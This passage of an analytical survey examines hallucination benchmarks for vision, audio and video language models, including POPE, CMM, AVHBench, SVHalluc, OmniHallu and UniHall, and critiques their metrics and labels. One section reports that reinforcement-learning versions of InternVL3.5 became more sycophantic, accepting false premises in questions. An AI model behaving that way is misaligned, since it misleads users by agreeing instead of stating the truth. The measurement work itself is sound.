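Correcting the labels also changed the ranking. On average F1, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, while InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The 78B model answers yes less often (to 43.7% of the original questions, against 54.0% for the 26B model), so it had lost more points for correctly denying objects that annotators had wrongly marked as present. Part of the original gap came from the use of F1. On the old labels, the 26B and 78B models had almost identical balanced scores, 89.5% and 89.4%, but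 F1 scores of 90.1% and 88.7%. On the corrected labels, their balanced scores are 92.6% and 94.7%.

Most of the errors that POPE still records for strong models may come from wrong labels or ambiguous questions. *SpecLook* (2026), a paper on speeding up models that inspect a picture in several steps, examined 234 answers that its system gave after a single view and that POPE counted as wrong. On the new labels, 137 were right, 41 concerned ambiguous questions, and 56 were real mistakes. Neuhaus and Hein add that many models already score above 90% on both present and absent objects, so correcting the labels does not make the test much harder. All 17 models had original F1 scores between 85.7% and 90.1%. If a model's POPE score moves by a point or two after its developers add audio, faulty labels could easily account for the change.

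### Extending the test to sound

Leng and colleagues applied the yes-or-no format to video and sound in *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (CMM). They collected 1,200 clips, 200 in each of six categories, and wrote two questions for each clip, one about something present and one about something absent. The questions take the form "Did you see … in the video?" or "Did you hear … in the audio?"

| Category | What the model receives | Example of an absent thing |
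|---|---|---|
| Visual-language | Video without sound | A phone, when only a person is in view |
| Audio-language | Sound only | Barking, when the dog only whimpers |
| Visual-audio-language | Video with sound | A tree, when birds are chirping |
| Visual dominance | Video with sound | Hammering, when a hammer lies in view |
| Audio dominance | Video with sound | Lightning, when thunder is audible |
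| Language dominance | Video without sound | A yellow banana, when the banana is black |

The first three categories target spurious correlations. Leng and colleagues took frequent objects, sounds and pairings from large collections of captioned clips, then asked models about them in clips where they were missing. The other three categories target overreliance on one modality. For the visual dominance tests, one program listed the sound sources mentioned in a clip's caption and another listed the objects in its frames. People then checked the clips where a visible object had no matching sound. For the language dominance tests, Leng and colleagues searched YouTube for videos that defy common sense, such as fish flying through the air.

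To test whether familiar pairings cause the errors, they used a co-occurrence score. If S(i) is the set of captions that mention thing i, the score for a pair is

|S(i) ∩ S(j)| / (|S(i)| + |S(j)|)

and the score for a clip is the sum over its relevant pairs. Suppose 1,000 captions mention a bird, 3,000 mention a tree and 400 mention both. The score is 400/4,000, or 0.1. It would be 0.5 if the two always appeared together. Leng and colleagues put questions about absent things to three open models, with 200 clips for each kind of correlation, and found that false "yes" answers went with higher scores.

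This extends the result of POPE's adversarial version from pictures to sound, but the evidence is less clear. Leng and colleagues pooled the answers of the three models, one of which, GroundingGPT, answers yes to almost everything. Things that often appear together also tend to be common on their own, and the pooled comparison cannot separate the effect of pairing from the effect of frequency.

To study overreliance, Leng and colleagues ran three case studies on the model VideoLLaMA2, each using one clip: the silent hammer, the thunder without lightning and the finger skateboarding. The more they blurred the hammer video, the less likely the model was to falsely report hammering. Adding noise to the thunder likewise made it less likely to falsely report lightning. But blurring the skateboarding video made the model more likely to report seeing shoes on feet.

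The case studies therefore differ on whether an extra input helps. The picture misled the model when the question was about sound, but kept it from relying on its language prior when the question was about the picture. With one clip of each kind, the case studies can only illustrate this difference. Leng and colleagues also did not report how blurring affected questions whose right answer was yes. Blurring might have made the model less likely to report any sound, including real ones.

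### Whether audio made every model worse

Gemini 1.5 Pro had a hallucination resistance of 90.5% on picture-only items in the visual-language category, but only 14.5% on the sound-only items, so it answered "yes" to 171 of the 200 questions about absent sounds. Leng and colleagues conclude that "the introduction of audio intensifies hallucinations across all models". The table gives their figures for the six models that take both picture and sound, and the balanced scores calculated from them.

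| Model | Resistance: picture only | Resistance: sound only | Resistance: both | Balanced: picture only | Balanced: sound only | Balanced: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.5 | 14.5 | 67.0 | 90.8 | 54.3 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 90.0 | 39.5 | 70.5 | 91.8 | 64.0 | 79.5 |
| Reka Core | 94.5 | 76.0 | 85.1 | 90.8 | 50.5 | 80.9 |
| GroundingGPT | 36.5 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 | 57.8 |
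| FAVOR | 55.0 | 45.0 | 69.0 | 73.0 | 69.8 | 81.8 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 86.0 | 94.0 | 98.0 | 80.5 | 85.8 | 88.0 |

Leng and colleagues' own figures contradict the statement about all models. VideoLLaMA2's resistance was 94.0% on sound-only items and 86.0% on picture-only items. VideoLLaMA2 and FAVOR both did better on items with both picture and sound than on picture-only items.

Answer bias makes the resistance figures hard to compare. Reka Core scored 76% on sound, against 14.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, because it usually answered no whether or not the sound was there. It answered yes to 25% of the sounds that were present (its perception accuracy) and 24% of those that were absent, for a balanced score of 50.5%. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually answered yes. It did so for 94% of the present sounds and 85.5% of the absent ones, for a balanced score of about 54%. VideoLLaMA2 answered yes to 77.5% and 6%, for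 a balanced score of about 86%. With 200 questions of each kind, chance can move a balanced score by roughly three to five points either way, so Reka Core's result is indistinguishable from guessing and Gemini 1.5 Pro's is only just better.

The balanced score can understate the ability of a model that strongly favors one answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro may have assigned barking a higher probability when a dog barked than when it whimpered, yet still answered yes both times. The model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" would show this difference, which is hidden in one-word answers.

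Even the balanced scores do not measure the effect of adding audio, because each category uses different clips and questions. The sound-only items have no picture, so they test hearing instead of sight. They may also differ in difficulty. For example, a whimper and a bark come from the same animal and are easier to confuse than a person and a phone. The mix of questions about events and objects does not explain Gemini 1.5 Pro's gap between the two categories. All the sound-only questions are about events, while half of the picture-only questions are about objects, but the model's resistance was 93% even on the picture-only questions about events.

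The items with both picture and sound allow a closer comparison because half of their questions concern objects and half concern sounds. Gemini 1.5 Pro's resistance was 90% for objects and 44% for sounds, and FAVOR's was 85% and 53%. Leng and colleagues report significantly lower resistance for sounds in all six models, but the gaps for VideoLLaMA2 (99% and 97%) and Reka Core (86.7% and 83.5%) are too small to establish a difference. Most of the models were clearly weaker on sound, which Leng and colleagues attribute to the larger supply of visual training data.

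CMM's results for narrower models suggest that the weakness with sound did not come from combining modalities. Four models that take sound but no pictures had a resistance of 34.5% to 59% on the sound-only items. Their balanced scores ranged from 64% to 76%, within the range of 50% to 86% for the models that take both. On the picture-only items, seven models without audio had balanced scores of 72% to 92%, compared with 66% to 92% for the models with it. The comparison is weak because the models differ in other ways, including their training, but it gives no sign that adding audio made models worse at the picture-only items.

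The language prior also seems easier to correct than the paper's title implies. Leng and colleagues tested LLaVA-OneVision with language models of three sizes. Its resistance to hallucination on the language-dominance items rose from 55% with the smallest to 75.5% with the largest, but hardly changed on the visual-language items.

### The same questions with one input removed

A fairer test keeps the question and the clip the same and takes one input away. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2024) did this with six audio-visual models in *AVHBench*. Their test has 5,302 yes-or-no questions about 2,136 videos, nearly half of which have another clip's soundtrack. The first set of questions asks whether something audible is also visible, the second whether something visible is making a sound, and the third whether the picture and soundtrack match. The answers are evenly split between yes and no, so accuracy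 equals the balanced score. Kim and colleagues then repeated the first set with only the picture and the second with only the sound.

| Model | "Is it visible?", both inputs | "Is it visible?", picture only | "Is it making sound?", both inputs | "Is it making sound?", sound only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-InstructBLIP | 18.1 | 46.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 |
| ImageBind-LLM | 50.3 | 52.6 | 50.0 | 50.8 |
| Video-LLaMA | 50.1 | 50.0 | 50.2 | 58.4 |
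| ChatBridge | 52.9 | 56.5 | 32.8 | 52.6 |
| PandaGPT | 58.5 | 65.0 | 61.3 | 64.1 |
| OneLLM | 53.7 | 76.5 | 44.3 | 59.6 |

Accuracy was higher with one input in 11 of the 12 comparisons. This is the most direct support for the claim among the yes-or-no tests, but it has limits. Video-LLaMA answered yes to practically every question when it had both inputs, so its accuracy in that condition mostly reflected this habit. X-InstructBLIP did much worse than guessing with both inputs, and removing one only brought it back towards chance. Kim and colleagues also note that PandaGPT and Video-LLaMA were trained without any audio data, and that OneLLM, which gained the most from removing an input on the first set apart from X-InstructBLIP, had no joint training on several inputs. Most of the loss of accuracy with two inputs therefore appeared in models that had not been trained to use them together.

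The choice of questions also rules out most of the benefit a second input could bring. In the first set, the thing asked about makes a sound whether or not it is visible, so hearing it does not help a model answer. An ideal predictor would ignore the sound and do equally well with or without it. AVHBench tests whether real models can ignore it too, which is a narrower question than whether sound helps or harms in ordinary use.

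Kim and colleagues then trained Video-LLaMA with audio and with 87,624 questions like those in the test. With both inputs, its accuracy rose from about 50% to 83.9% on visible things and 77.3% on sounds. With a single input, the trained model scored 85.2% and 81.1%, so adding the second input still lowered its accuracy, but only by 1.3 and 3.8 points.

Kim and colleagues also gave the models' language components written captions in place of the picture and sound. Accuracy generally rose, which they take as a sign that the models have trouble with complex multimodal signals. But the captions came from two specialist models, one for video and one for audio, that had beaten all six audio-visual models on the single-input questions. The improvement may therefore come as much from the specialists' better perception as from the switch to text.

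Speech raises a different difficulty because people often talk about things that are not in view. *SVHalluc* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,405 questions based on narrated cooking videos, some paired with narration from another video. Three tasks concern meaning: whether the speech matches the scene, whether a particular object is visible, and whether a particular event is. Three more concern time, including whether the narrator is describing something that happens now, earlier or later.

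Most open models answered yes to nearly every question about matching. Qwen3-Omni answered yes for every matching pair of speech and video and for about 90% of the mismatched pairs, so its accuracy was 55.1%. The older Qwen2.5-Omni reached 77.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 93.1%. When asked whether speech and action happened at the same time, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.2%, while every open model scored within about a point of chance.

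Zhang and colleagues checked whether Qwen3-Omni had misheard the speech. When asked to transcribe it, the model got about 9% of the words wrong, measured against the output of a dedicated speech recogniser, and it accurately identified when the speech occurred. Its mistakes therefore came from how it combined the speech with the picture. A score for the final answer alone could not have distinguished this problem from mishearing.

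They then removed one input at a time.

| Task | Both inputs | Video only | Sound only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this object visible? | 79.5 | 84.9 | 49.3 | 50.0 |
| Is this event visible? | 74.3 | 87.1 | 80.3 | 50.0 |
| What is happening while the narrator speaks? | 61.8 | 47.2 | 50.5 | 33.3 |

Removing the soundtrack improved Qwen3-Omni's answers about visible objects and events, which don't require sound, but worsened its answers to questions that depend on knowing when someone spoke. Without any video, the model still correctly judged in 80.3% of cases whether an event was visible, a higher score than with both video and sound. Zhang and colleagues made the false events by combining an action from the speech with an object from the picture, or the reverse, and some of these combinations may be unlikely enough for a model to reject them without the video.

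Many wrong answers also stay the same when an input is removed. Sun and colleagues gave the SVHalluc questions to another open model, OmniVinci, with sound alone, video alone and both. In 1,791 cases it gave the same answer all three times, and 806 of those answers were wrong. OmniVinci made about 1,180 errors with both inputs (50.9% accuracy), so roughly two thirds of them also appeared with each input alone. Part of this overlap is unavoidable, because nobody can tell from one input whether speech and video match. Still, the extra input failed to correct these errors rather than causing them.

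### Scores of newer models

Sun and colleagues report the most recent results on all three audio-visual tests, which they measured as a baseline for a new decoding method. For CMM they report only visual and audio dominance, so their figures are not comparable with the overall scores from 2024. Over the same two categories, the older results average 72.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 73.1% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 76.9% for VideoLLaMA2, the best of the six.

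| Model | CMM: questions about sounds | CMM: questions about objects | CMM: average | AVHBench | SVHalluc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2-AV-7B | 72.3 | 82.3 | 77.3 | 72.6 | 51.7 |
| OmniVinci | 81.0 | 83.8 | 82.4 | 71.1 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 70.8 | 85.3 | 78.0 | 75.8 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 66.5 | 70.3 | 68.4 | 75.5 | 64.7 |

These models score far higher on AVHBench than the first six, most of which were close to chance or below it. The gain on CMM is smaller, and the larger Qwen2.5-Omni does worse than the smaller one. On SVHalluc, VideoLLaMA2-AV-7B and OmniVinci score only slightly above the 46% or so expected from guessing. All four models still score lower on CMM's questions about sounds than on those about objects, although OmniVinci's gap is under three points.

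These are open models, and stronger commercial ones may behave differently, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did on SVHalluc. But Gemini 2.5 Pro still recognizes sounds less accurately than pictures. *XModBench* (2025) is a multiple-choice test that presents the same kinds of content as sounds and as pictures. In its general set, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched pictures to text correctly 98.4% of the time and sounds to text 81.1% of the time. For musical instruments, the figures were 97.2% and 47.8%. A wrong choice on such a test may be a misperception rather than an invention, but a model that often mistakes one instrument for another will also make false statements when asked what it hears. *C³PO* (2026) reports that the later Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores well below people on a test that includes conflicting inputs, even though a Gemini model generated the test items, which may have given it an advantage.

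## Checking descriptions and generated media claim by claim

Instead of asking yes-or-no questions, evaluators can have the model write a description and then check each statement in it. They have to decide what counts as one statement, and that choice alone can change the hallucination rate of a single caption from 25% to 100%.

### Counting invented objects

The best-known early measure for captions is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, which Anna Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. They designed it for MSCOCO, the photograph collection that POPE also uses. A program finds every word in the caption that names one of MSCOCO's 80 kinds of object and looks up whether the photograph's annotations include that object. CHAIR has two forms:

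CHAIR per object = invented objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIR per sentence = sentences with at least one invented object ÷ all sentences

A photograph shows a man on a bench with a black dog, in front of a hedge. A model writes: "A man is sitting on a bench with his brown dog. A bicycle leans against the wall behind them." The caption names four MSCOCO objects (person, bench, dog and bicycle), and only the bicycle is absent, so CHAIR per object is 25%. One of the two sentences mentions the bicycle, so CHAIR per sentence is 50%. Researchers often treat a long description as one sentence, and by that method this caption would score 100%.

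The per-object form of CHAIR is less sensitive to caption length, but the wording of the request still affects it. The per-object score shifted when Li and colleagues reworded their caption request to LLaVA.

CHAIR misses two of the caption's mistakes. The caption gets the black dog's colour wrong, but CHAIR doesn't check colours. It also mentions a wall that isn't there, but "wall" is not among the 80 kinds of object CHAIR checks. CHAIR also depends on the same annotations in which Neuhaus and Hein found many errors, so it can count a real object as invented if the annotators overlooked it.

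*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* compares later tests that loosened these limits. AMBER keeps fixed rules but covers attributes and relations as well as objects. OpenCHAIR uses synthetic images and has a language model judge objects of any kind, and CCEval combines CHAIR with GPT-4. M-HalDetect relies on human annotators. Using a language model as the judge removes the need for a fixed word list, but the model's mistakes then affect the score.

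### From objects to atomic claims

Checkers can go further and split the whole text into atomic claims, which are statements small enough to be true or false on their own. In *OmniHallu*, Yang and colleagues do this, then verify each claim and combine the evidence into a verdict. They adapted the method from UNIHD, a 2024 system for images, and extended it to video and audio.

GPT-4.1 does the splitting. It might turn the caption about the man on the bench into six claims.

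| Claim | What the photograph shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A man is sitting on a bench | He is | Supported |
| A dog is with him | It is | Supported |
| The dog is brown | It is black | Hallucinated |
| There is a bicycle behind them | There is no bicycle | Hallucinated |
| There is a wall behind them | There is a hedge | Hallucinated |
| The bicycle leans against the wall | Neither is there | Hallucinated |

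The claim-level rate is four out of six, or 67%. If GPT-4.1 had kept the second sentence as a single claim, the rate would have been two out of four, or 50%. The caption also says "his" dog, but the photograph doesn't show who owns it. A strict checker would add this as a seventh claim and mark it unsupported, raising the rate to five out of seven, or 71%. Claim-level rates are therefore comparable only if the same splitter, with the same instructions, processed all the texts.

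Yang and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's claims with human-written claims on 300 samples. GPT-4.1 covered 96% of the human claims for images, 92% for video and 89% for audio. It works from text alone in all three cases, so the decline must come from the texts, not from difficulty processing images, video or audio.

Next, Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro, which detects whatever object a phrase names, would search the photograph for the bicycle and find none. Three large vision-language models would each judge whether the dog is brown. For a video, GPT-4.1 first rewrites each claim as a question, and three models answer it from the relevant stretch of footage. For a sound recording, three audio-language models judge the claim directly. The majority vote decides, with each model weighted equally.

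In the last step, GPT-5.2 takes the vote, each model's judgement and the evidence behind it, then gives a final label with a reason. Suppose two models label the dog black and the third describes it as looking brown in the evening light. GPT-5.2 can weigh that explanation instead of counting votes. But if all three models make the same mistake, neither the vote nor GPT-5.2 is likely to correct it, because GPT-5.2 receives only their reports. The whole procedure takes about 15 seconds and costs about 12 cents per sample.

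For generated media, GPT-4.1 instead splits the prompt into claims, and the checkers look for each one in the picture, video or recording. If the prompt asks for a man on a bench with a black dog and the picture has no dog, the picture fails. If the picture also contains a bicycle that the prompt didn't ask for, nobody checks it, because no claim mentions it. The method therefore counts omissions in generated media and largely ignores additions, whereas in descriptions it counts only additions.

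### Why the OmniHallu rates are not comparable

The OmniHallu benchmark has 10,000 samples, of which 60% are descriptions and 40% are generated media. The ratio of images to video to audio is 5:3:2. Three trained annotators corrected the claims and labelled each one. Yang and colleagues kept a sample only if all three agreed, which removed about 24% of the original samples.

By these human labels, the hallucination rate is 48.1% for generated media and 39.2% for descriptions. The gap looks like direct evidence that richer outputs increase hallucination.

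Yang and colleagues do not specify whether these are shares of samples or of claims, but their overall rate of 42.8% matches the average of the two figures weighted 40 to 60, the ratio of the sample counts. If the two figures are shares of samples, length cannot explain the gap, because the prompts had fewer claims than the descriptions in every modality (3.8 against 4.2 for images, 4.1 against 5.6 for video and 3.1 against 3.5 for audio).

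The reversed procedure could explain it, though. Leaving something out of a picture and adding something to a caption are different failures, and a model could be prone to only one of them. If hallucination is defined as unsupported output, leaving a dog out of a picture doesn't count as hallucination.

The two sides of the comparison also have no systems in common. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote some of the image descriptions, while the video generators were Open-Sora 1.2 and CogVideoX-5B, both much weaker relative to the best systems of their kind. The tasks also differ. Most of the photographs came from everyday collections such as COCO and Flickr30k, but many of the prompts came from test sets built to be difficult, such as T2I-CompBench++, which asks for particular combinations of objects, attributes and relations.

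Yang and colleagues' breakdown for generated video shows how much the choice of prompts matters. Hallucination occurred in 23.2% of cases with simple prompts (one action, under ten seconds) and in 40.3% with complex ones (four or more actions, over twenty seconds). That difference of 17 points is nearly twice the gap between generated media and descriptions. If these figures count the same thing as the 48.1%, generated images and sounds together had a rate above 50%, since even the most complex videos stayed near 40%. If more demanding outputs led to more hallucination, one would expect video to have the higher rate.

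Sample selection adds more uncertainty. Yang and colleagues fixed the mix of error types in advance (35% objects, 25% attributes, 25% events and 15% relations) and kept only samples on which all three annotators agreed. This removed unclear cases, which may have been more common in some directions than in others. They describe 4,000 of the final samples as human-curated and 6,000 as generated by models and audited by people. The benchmark is reasonable for testing detectors, which need plenty of errors of each kind, but poor for estimating how often models make those errors.

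A fair comparison would use one model that both describes and generates media, test it on the same scenes in both tasks, and count additions and omissions in each.

### Weaker checkers for video and sound

The detector scores form a clear gradient. The table gives them as macro F1, the average of the F1 score for finding hallucinated claims and the F1 score for finding claims that are not hallucinated. The "best earlier method" for images is UNIHD. For video and audio, it is a single model that reasons step by step about each claim.

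| Task | Full method | Same, with GPT-4.1 as final judge | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about images | 83.0 | 78.4 | 78.9 |
| Images from text | 81.8 | 76.8 | 78.5 |
| Text about video | 77.1 | 71.8 | 70.1 |
| Video from text | 75.6 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
| Text about audio | 74.1 | 67.6 | 66.3 |
| Audio from text | 73.4 | 67.2 | 65.3 |

Most of the improvement over earlier methods comes from GPT-5.2. With GPT-4.1 as the final judge, the method is only one to two points ahead on video and audio, and UNIHD with the same model does slightly better on images.

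Yang and colleagues attribute the decline from images to audio partly to the difficulty of each modality and partly to the tools. Their main vision checkers have over 70 billion parameters, while their audio checkers are far smaller. One of their tests suggests that the tools matter more. When they replaced the large video checkers with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, scores fell from 76.6 to 62.5 for text about video and from 74.8 to 59.3 for generated video. With these checkers, which are closer in size to the audio ones, detection was worse for video than for audio.

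The causes of wrong verdicts also vary by modality. Yang and colleagues examined 50 misclassified samples per task and found that the image checkers mostly missed small or half-hidden objects and subtle attributes. The video checkers confused the order of events or overlooked a step between distant frames. The audio checkers had trouble separating overlapping sounds. In all three modalities, claims about objects were the easiest to check and claims about relations were the hardest.

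A weak checker makes a model look worse if the model is in fact fairly reliable. Let r be the true share of hallucinated claims, c the share of those that the checker catches, and f the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

m = r·c + (1 − r)·f

The full method catches 81.3% of hallucinated claims in image descriptions and wrongly flags 17.3% of accurate ones. For audio descriptions, it catches 72.1% and wrongly flags 26.6%. If a model's true hallucination rate were 10% for both, its measured rate would be about 24% for images and 31% for audio, a seven-point gap caused entirely by the checker. At a true rate of 40%, the measured rates would be 43% and 45%, so the checker distorts results more for better models.

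Anyone who knows c and f can solve the equation for r and correct the result:

r = (m − f) ÷ (c − f)

But c and f may change with each new model, because a better model makes fewer obvious mistakes and the remaining ones are harder to catch. The 48.1% and 39.2% avoid this bias because they come from human labels. Automatic comparisons of a model's reliability across modalities are still subject to it, so if a study found more hallucination about sound than about pictures, the difference could come from how accurately its checker handles each.

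### Whether people agree on the labels

Human labels also get less consistent as modalities are added, but how much less depends on the question. Yang and colleagues measured agreement among their annotators with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Before they removed disputed samples, kappa was 0.89 for images, 0.86 for video and 0.83 for audio. This decline is small, and undersized checking models cannot be the cause.

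Ji and colleagues instead had annotators choose the better of two outputs. The annotators agreed about as often on video as on still pictures. They agreed 73.2% of the time on plain text, 62.5% on text about images and 58.7% on generated audio. These rates look closer to the kappas than they are, because two annotators choosing at random would agree half the time. Corrected for chance, and assuming that neither answer is favoured overall, the rates become about 0.46, 0.25 and 0.17. People evidently find it far easier to agree on whether a specific claim matches a recording than on which of two recordings better fits a prompt.

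A simple model gives a rough estimate of how noisy the preference labels are. If one output is really better and each annotator independently picks it with probability p, two annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The observed agreement then implies that p is 84% for text, 75% for text about images and 71% for generated audio. Even a majority vote of three annotators would be right only about 80% of the time for audio, still worse than a single annotator for text. Some of the disagreement may be a legitimate difference of taste, in which case there is no right label.

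Ji and colleagues raised agreement by having annotators also explain in writing what was wrong with an output and how to improve it. Agreement rose to 70.5% for text about images and 64.3% for generated audio, with a smaller gain for text, to 74.1%. Having to name a specific fault probably moves annotators closer to checking claims. Ji and colleagues later used this feedback to train models, but a model that people prefer does not necessarily hallucinate less.

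### Wordy answers and the choice of metric

With text answers about images, the choice of metric can reverse a comparison between models. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* introduces UniHall, a set of 2,170 questions about images, and scores the answers in four ways:

- The generic rate gives one verdict per answer. A program first compares the answer with a list of known wrong answers and flags it if it resembles one. Otherwise the answer passes.
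- The breakdown rate splits the answer into claims by fixed rules and counts the share that the evidence contradicts or does not support.
- The structured rate also works claim by claim, but GPT models do the splitting and judging, a detector checks for objects, and each claim gets a severity between 0 and 1.
- The general score is a GPT model's single rating of the whole answer from 0 to 10, which the developers rescale to between 0 and 1.

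One UniHall question asks for the colour of a car, with blue listed as the right answer and yellow and red as wrong ones. Under the generic rate, "Blue" passes, but "The car is blue, and there is a red van behind it" risks a flag even if the van is there, because the program checks for wrong answers first. The rate can also miss false answers, because the published rule counts an answer as clean if it resembles nothing on either list, and the average question has fewer than one listed wrong answer.

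The table compares the generic and structured rates for the GPT-5 and Gemini models.

| Model | Generic: yes-or-no questions | Generic: open questions | Generic: all | Structured: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22.0 | 28.8 | 26.0 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 25.8 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5 | 32.1 | 27.7 | 45.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.2 | 44.7 | 35.4 | 43.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6 | 40.8 | 32.8 | 43.7 |
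| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.9 | 40.6 | 32.0 | 42.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.0 | 40.2 | 32.2 | 44.0 |

The Gemini models look clearly worse than the GPT-5 models on the generic rate, but are level with them or slightly better on the structured rate. The UniHall paper attributes this to Gemini's longer answers, and the results by question type support that explanation. The two families have almost the same rates on yes-or-no questions, where only one word is judged. The whole gap comes from the open questions, where answers can be any length.

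Human ratings complicate this explanation, because the two claim-level metrics, which are supposed to correct for wordiness, match them least. UniHall reports agreement with human judgement as a kappa of 0.55 for the general score, 0.48 for the generic rate, 0.34 for the breakdown rate and 0.29 for the structured rate. It suggests that people judge an answer as a whole, and a reader may well object to one invented detail as much in a long answer as in a short one. But automatically splitting answers into claims and judging each one may also introduce more mistakes. The claim-level result for Gemini is good evidence that wordiness inflates the generic rate, but weaker evidence that the two families are equally reliable.

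UniHall's totals also count errors other than unsupported claims about the input. Only about 1,000 of the questions concern objects in the image. Another 600 concern knowledge, such as invented references, and many of the mistakes on these are factual errors. The remaining 570 test how a model handles its instructions. Of these, 200 have no answer, such as one that asks for the last digit of pi, and the model should decline them. Most models failed almost all of these 200, which alone adds about nine points to their overall generic rates.

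### Newer versions and added clutter

*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that newer and more capable models are sometimes worse than the ones they replace. The generic rate rose from 29.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 32.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, but the breakdown rate fell from 50.1% to 45.6%. Most of the increase in the generic rate came from questions about instructions, where the rate rose from 42.6% to 52.7%. The rate for objects rose by two points, and the rate for knowledge barely changed.

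GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 differ by less than two points, which could be due to chance with this many questions. Gemini 3 Flash did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on the generic rate, and GLM-4.6V-Flash did better than the earlier GLM-4.1V-9B (34.6% against 40.9%). The results do not support a general trend in either direction.

A clearer pattern appears in InternVL3.5, an open model family whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. The table gives the generic rates for the first version and for the last, which had also been trained with reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for preferred answers). Sycophancy here means going along with a false premise in the question.

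| Size | Objects: first version | Objects: last version | Sycophancy: first version | Sycophancy: last version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 36.6 | 35.6 | 18.5 | 36.5 |
| 14B | 36.8 | 34.1 | 24.5 | 39.0 |
| 30B | 35.0 | 33.0 | 12.5 | 22.0 |
| 38B | 36.3 | 32.7 | 26.5 | 33.5 |

Sycophancy rose at every model size, while errors about objects fell slightly. UniHall describes the rise as a side effect of training models to be helpful. But the version of MiMo-VL-7B trained with reinforcement learning was slightly less sycophantic than the version without it. All of these models take in images and text and produce text, so the comparisons concern training, not the addition of a modality.

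UniHall's stress tests come closer to testing the effect of extra input, because they add material that leaves the right answer unchanged. The added text may be an irrelevant passage, redundant conditions, a false suggestion that the prompt then denies, or an appeal to expert authority. The added visual material may be stickers and logos around the picture, several altered copies of it, or unrelated pictures with an instruction to use only one. On average, prompts grew to about 17 times their original length.

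The generic rate rose from 29.8% to 36.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 28.2% to 34.2% for GPT-5.2. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash correctly reported that a picture contained no car, but reported one after the developers changed the picture's style and added a misleading suggestion to the prompt.

These increases don't measure what extra input does in ordinary use, because a search program chose the additions for their ability to cause errors. It tried 1,024 combinations of changes on small batches of questions and kept whichever produced the most hallucination. Some of the added text was also misleading, not just unnecessary. UniHall's developers note, too, that longer prompts tend to draw longer answers, which the generic rate penalises. An increase of six or seven points is fairly modest for additions selected to cause errors. To isolate the effect of the input itself, a study would have to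 add ordinary text or pictures at random and compare claim-level rates for answers of similar length.

### True details in the wrong combination

Splitting a description into small claims can hide errors in how those claims are connected. Suppose a video shows a teacher and a student, and the student says that the experiment failed, but a model reports that the teacher said it. If the report is split into "there is a teacher", "someone is speaking" and "someone says the experiment failed", each claim is true, so checking them separately won't reveal that the model named the wrong speaker.

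Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniHalluc-L*, test links of this kind in long videos. They collected 638 videos with an average length of 24 minutes and wrote 1,800 pairs of claims. Both claims in a pair use people, sounds and events that really occur in the video, but one of them attaches something to the wrong speaker, moment or scene. The model sees one claim at a time, answers yes or no, and does not know that the claims come in pairs. It scores only if it accepts the true claim and rejects the false one:

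strict-pair accuracy = pairs with both answers right ÷ all pairs

A model that always answers yes scores zero, and random guessing scores 25%, so this scoring removes the advantage that POPE's F1 gave to models that habitually answer yes. It also makes scores look low, because a model that judged each claim correctly 57% of the time, independently, would score only about 32%.

| Model | Input | Strict-pair accuracy |
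|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Video only | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Video only | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Video and sound | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | Video and sound | 41.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Video and sound | 57.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Video and sound | 76.5 |

Scores vary far more among models that take the same inputs than between models with and without sound, so a model's quality matters more here than its number of modalities. The Qwen models with sound also did better than the most similar Qwen models without it. This is expected, since many of the claims concern who said something or when a sound occurred, and a model without audio can only guess. But on claims about whether a recurring figure is the same person, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which takes sound, scored 34.7%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which does not, scored 38.3%. A gap of that size could be chance.

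The "long-form" in the paper's subtitle refers to the videos, not the answers. Dong and colleagues did not test open-ended writing, so their results do not show whether the claim-level rate rises as a description gets longer. OmniHallu's results do not show this either, because its descriptions averaged at most 5.6 claims. Dong and colleagues did test more input within one modality, and accuracy improved when they gave the models more frames from each video, from 64 up to 256.

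## What models say when the image or sound is missing

Researchers can also test a model by asking about an image without sending one. Anything the model then reports seeing must come from the wording of the question or from the model's training, so this test isolates the language prior more cleanly than mismatched clips do. The same situation commonly arises by accident, when an upload fails or the program that passes messages to the model drops the attachment.

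### Questions about pictures nobody sent

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford University, introduced Phantom-0, a test that asks models about images they have not been given. It has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories, including X-rays, bird photographs, licence plates, circuit diagrams and paintings. Every question is worded as if an image were attached, for example "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The model received only the question text, with no further instructions, so it was not told that the image was missing.

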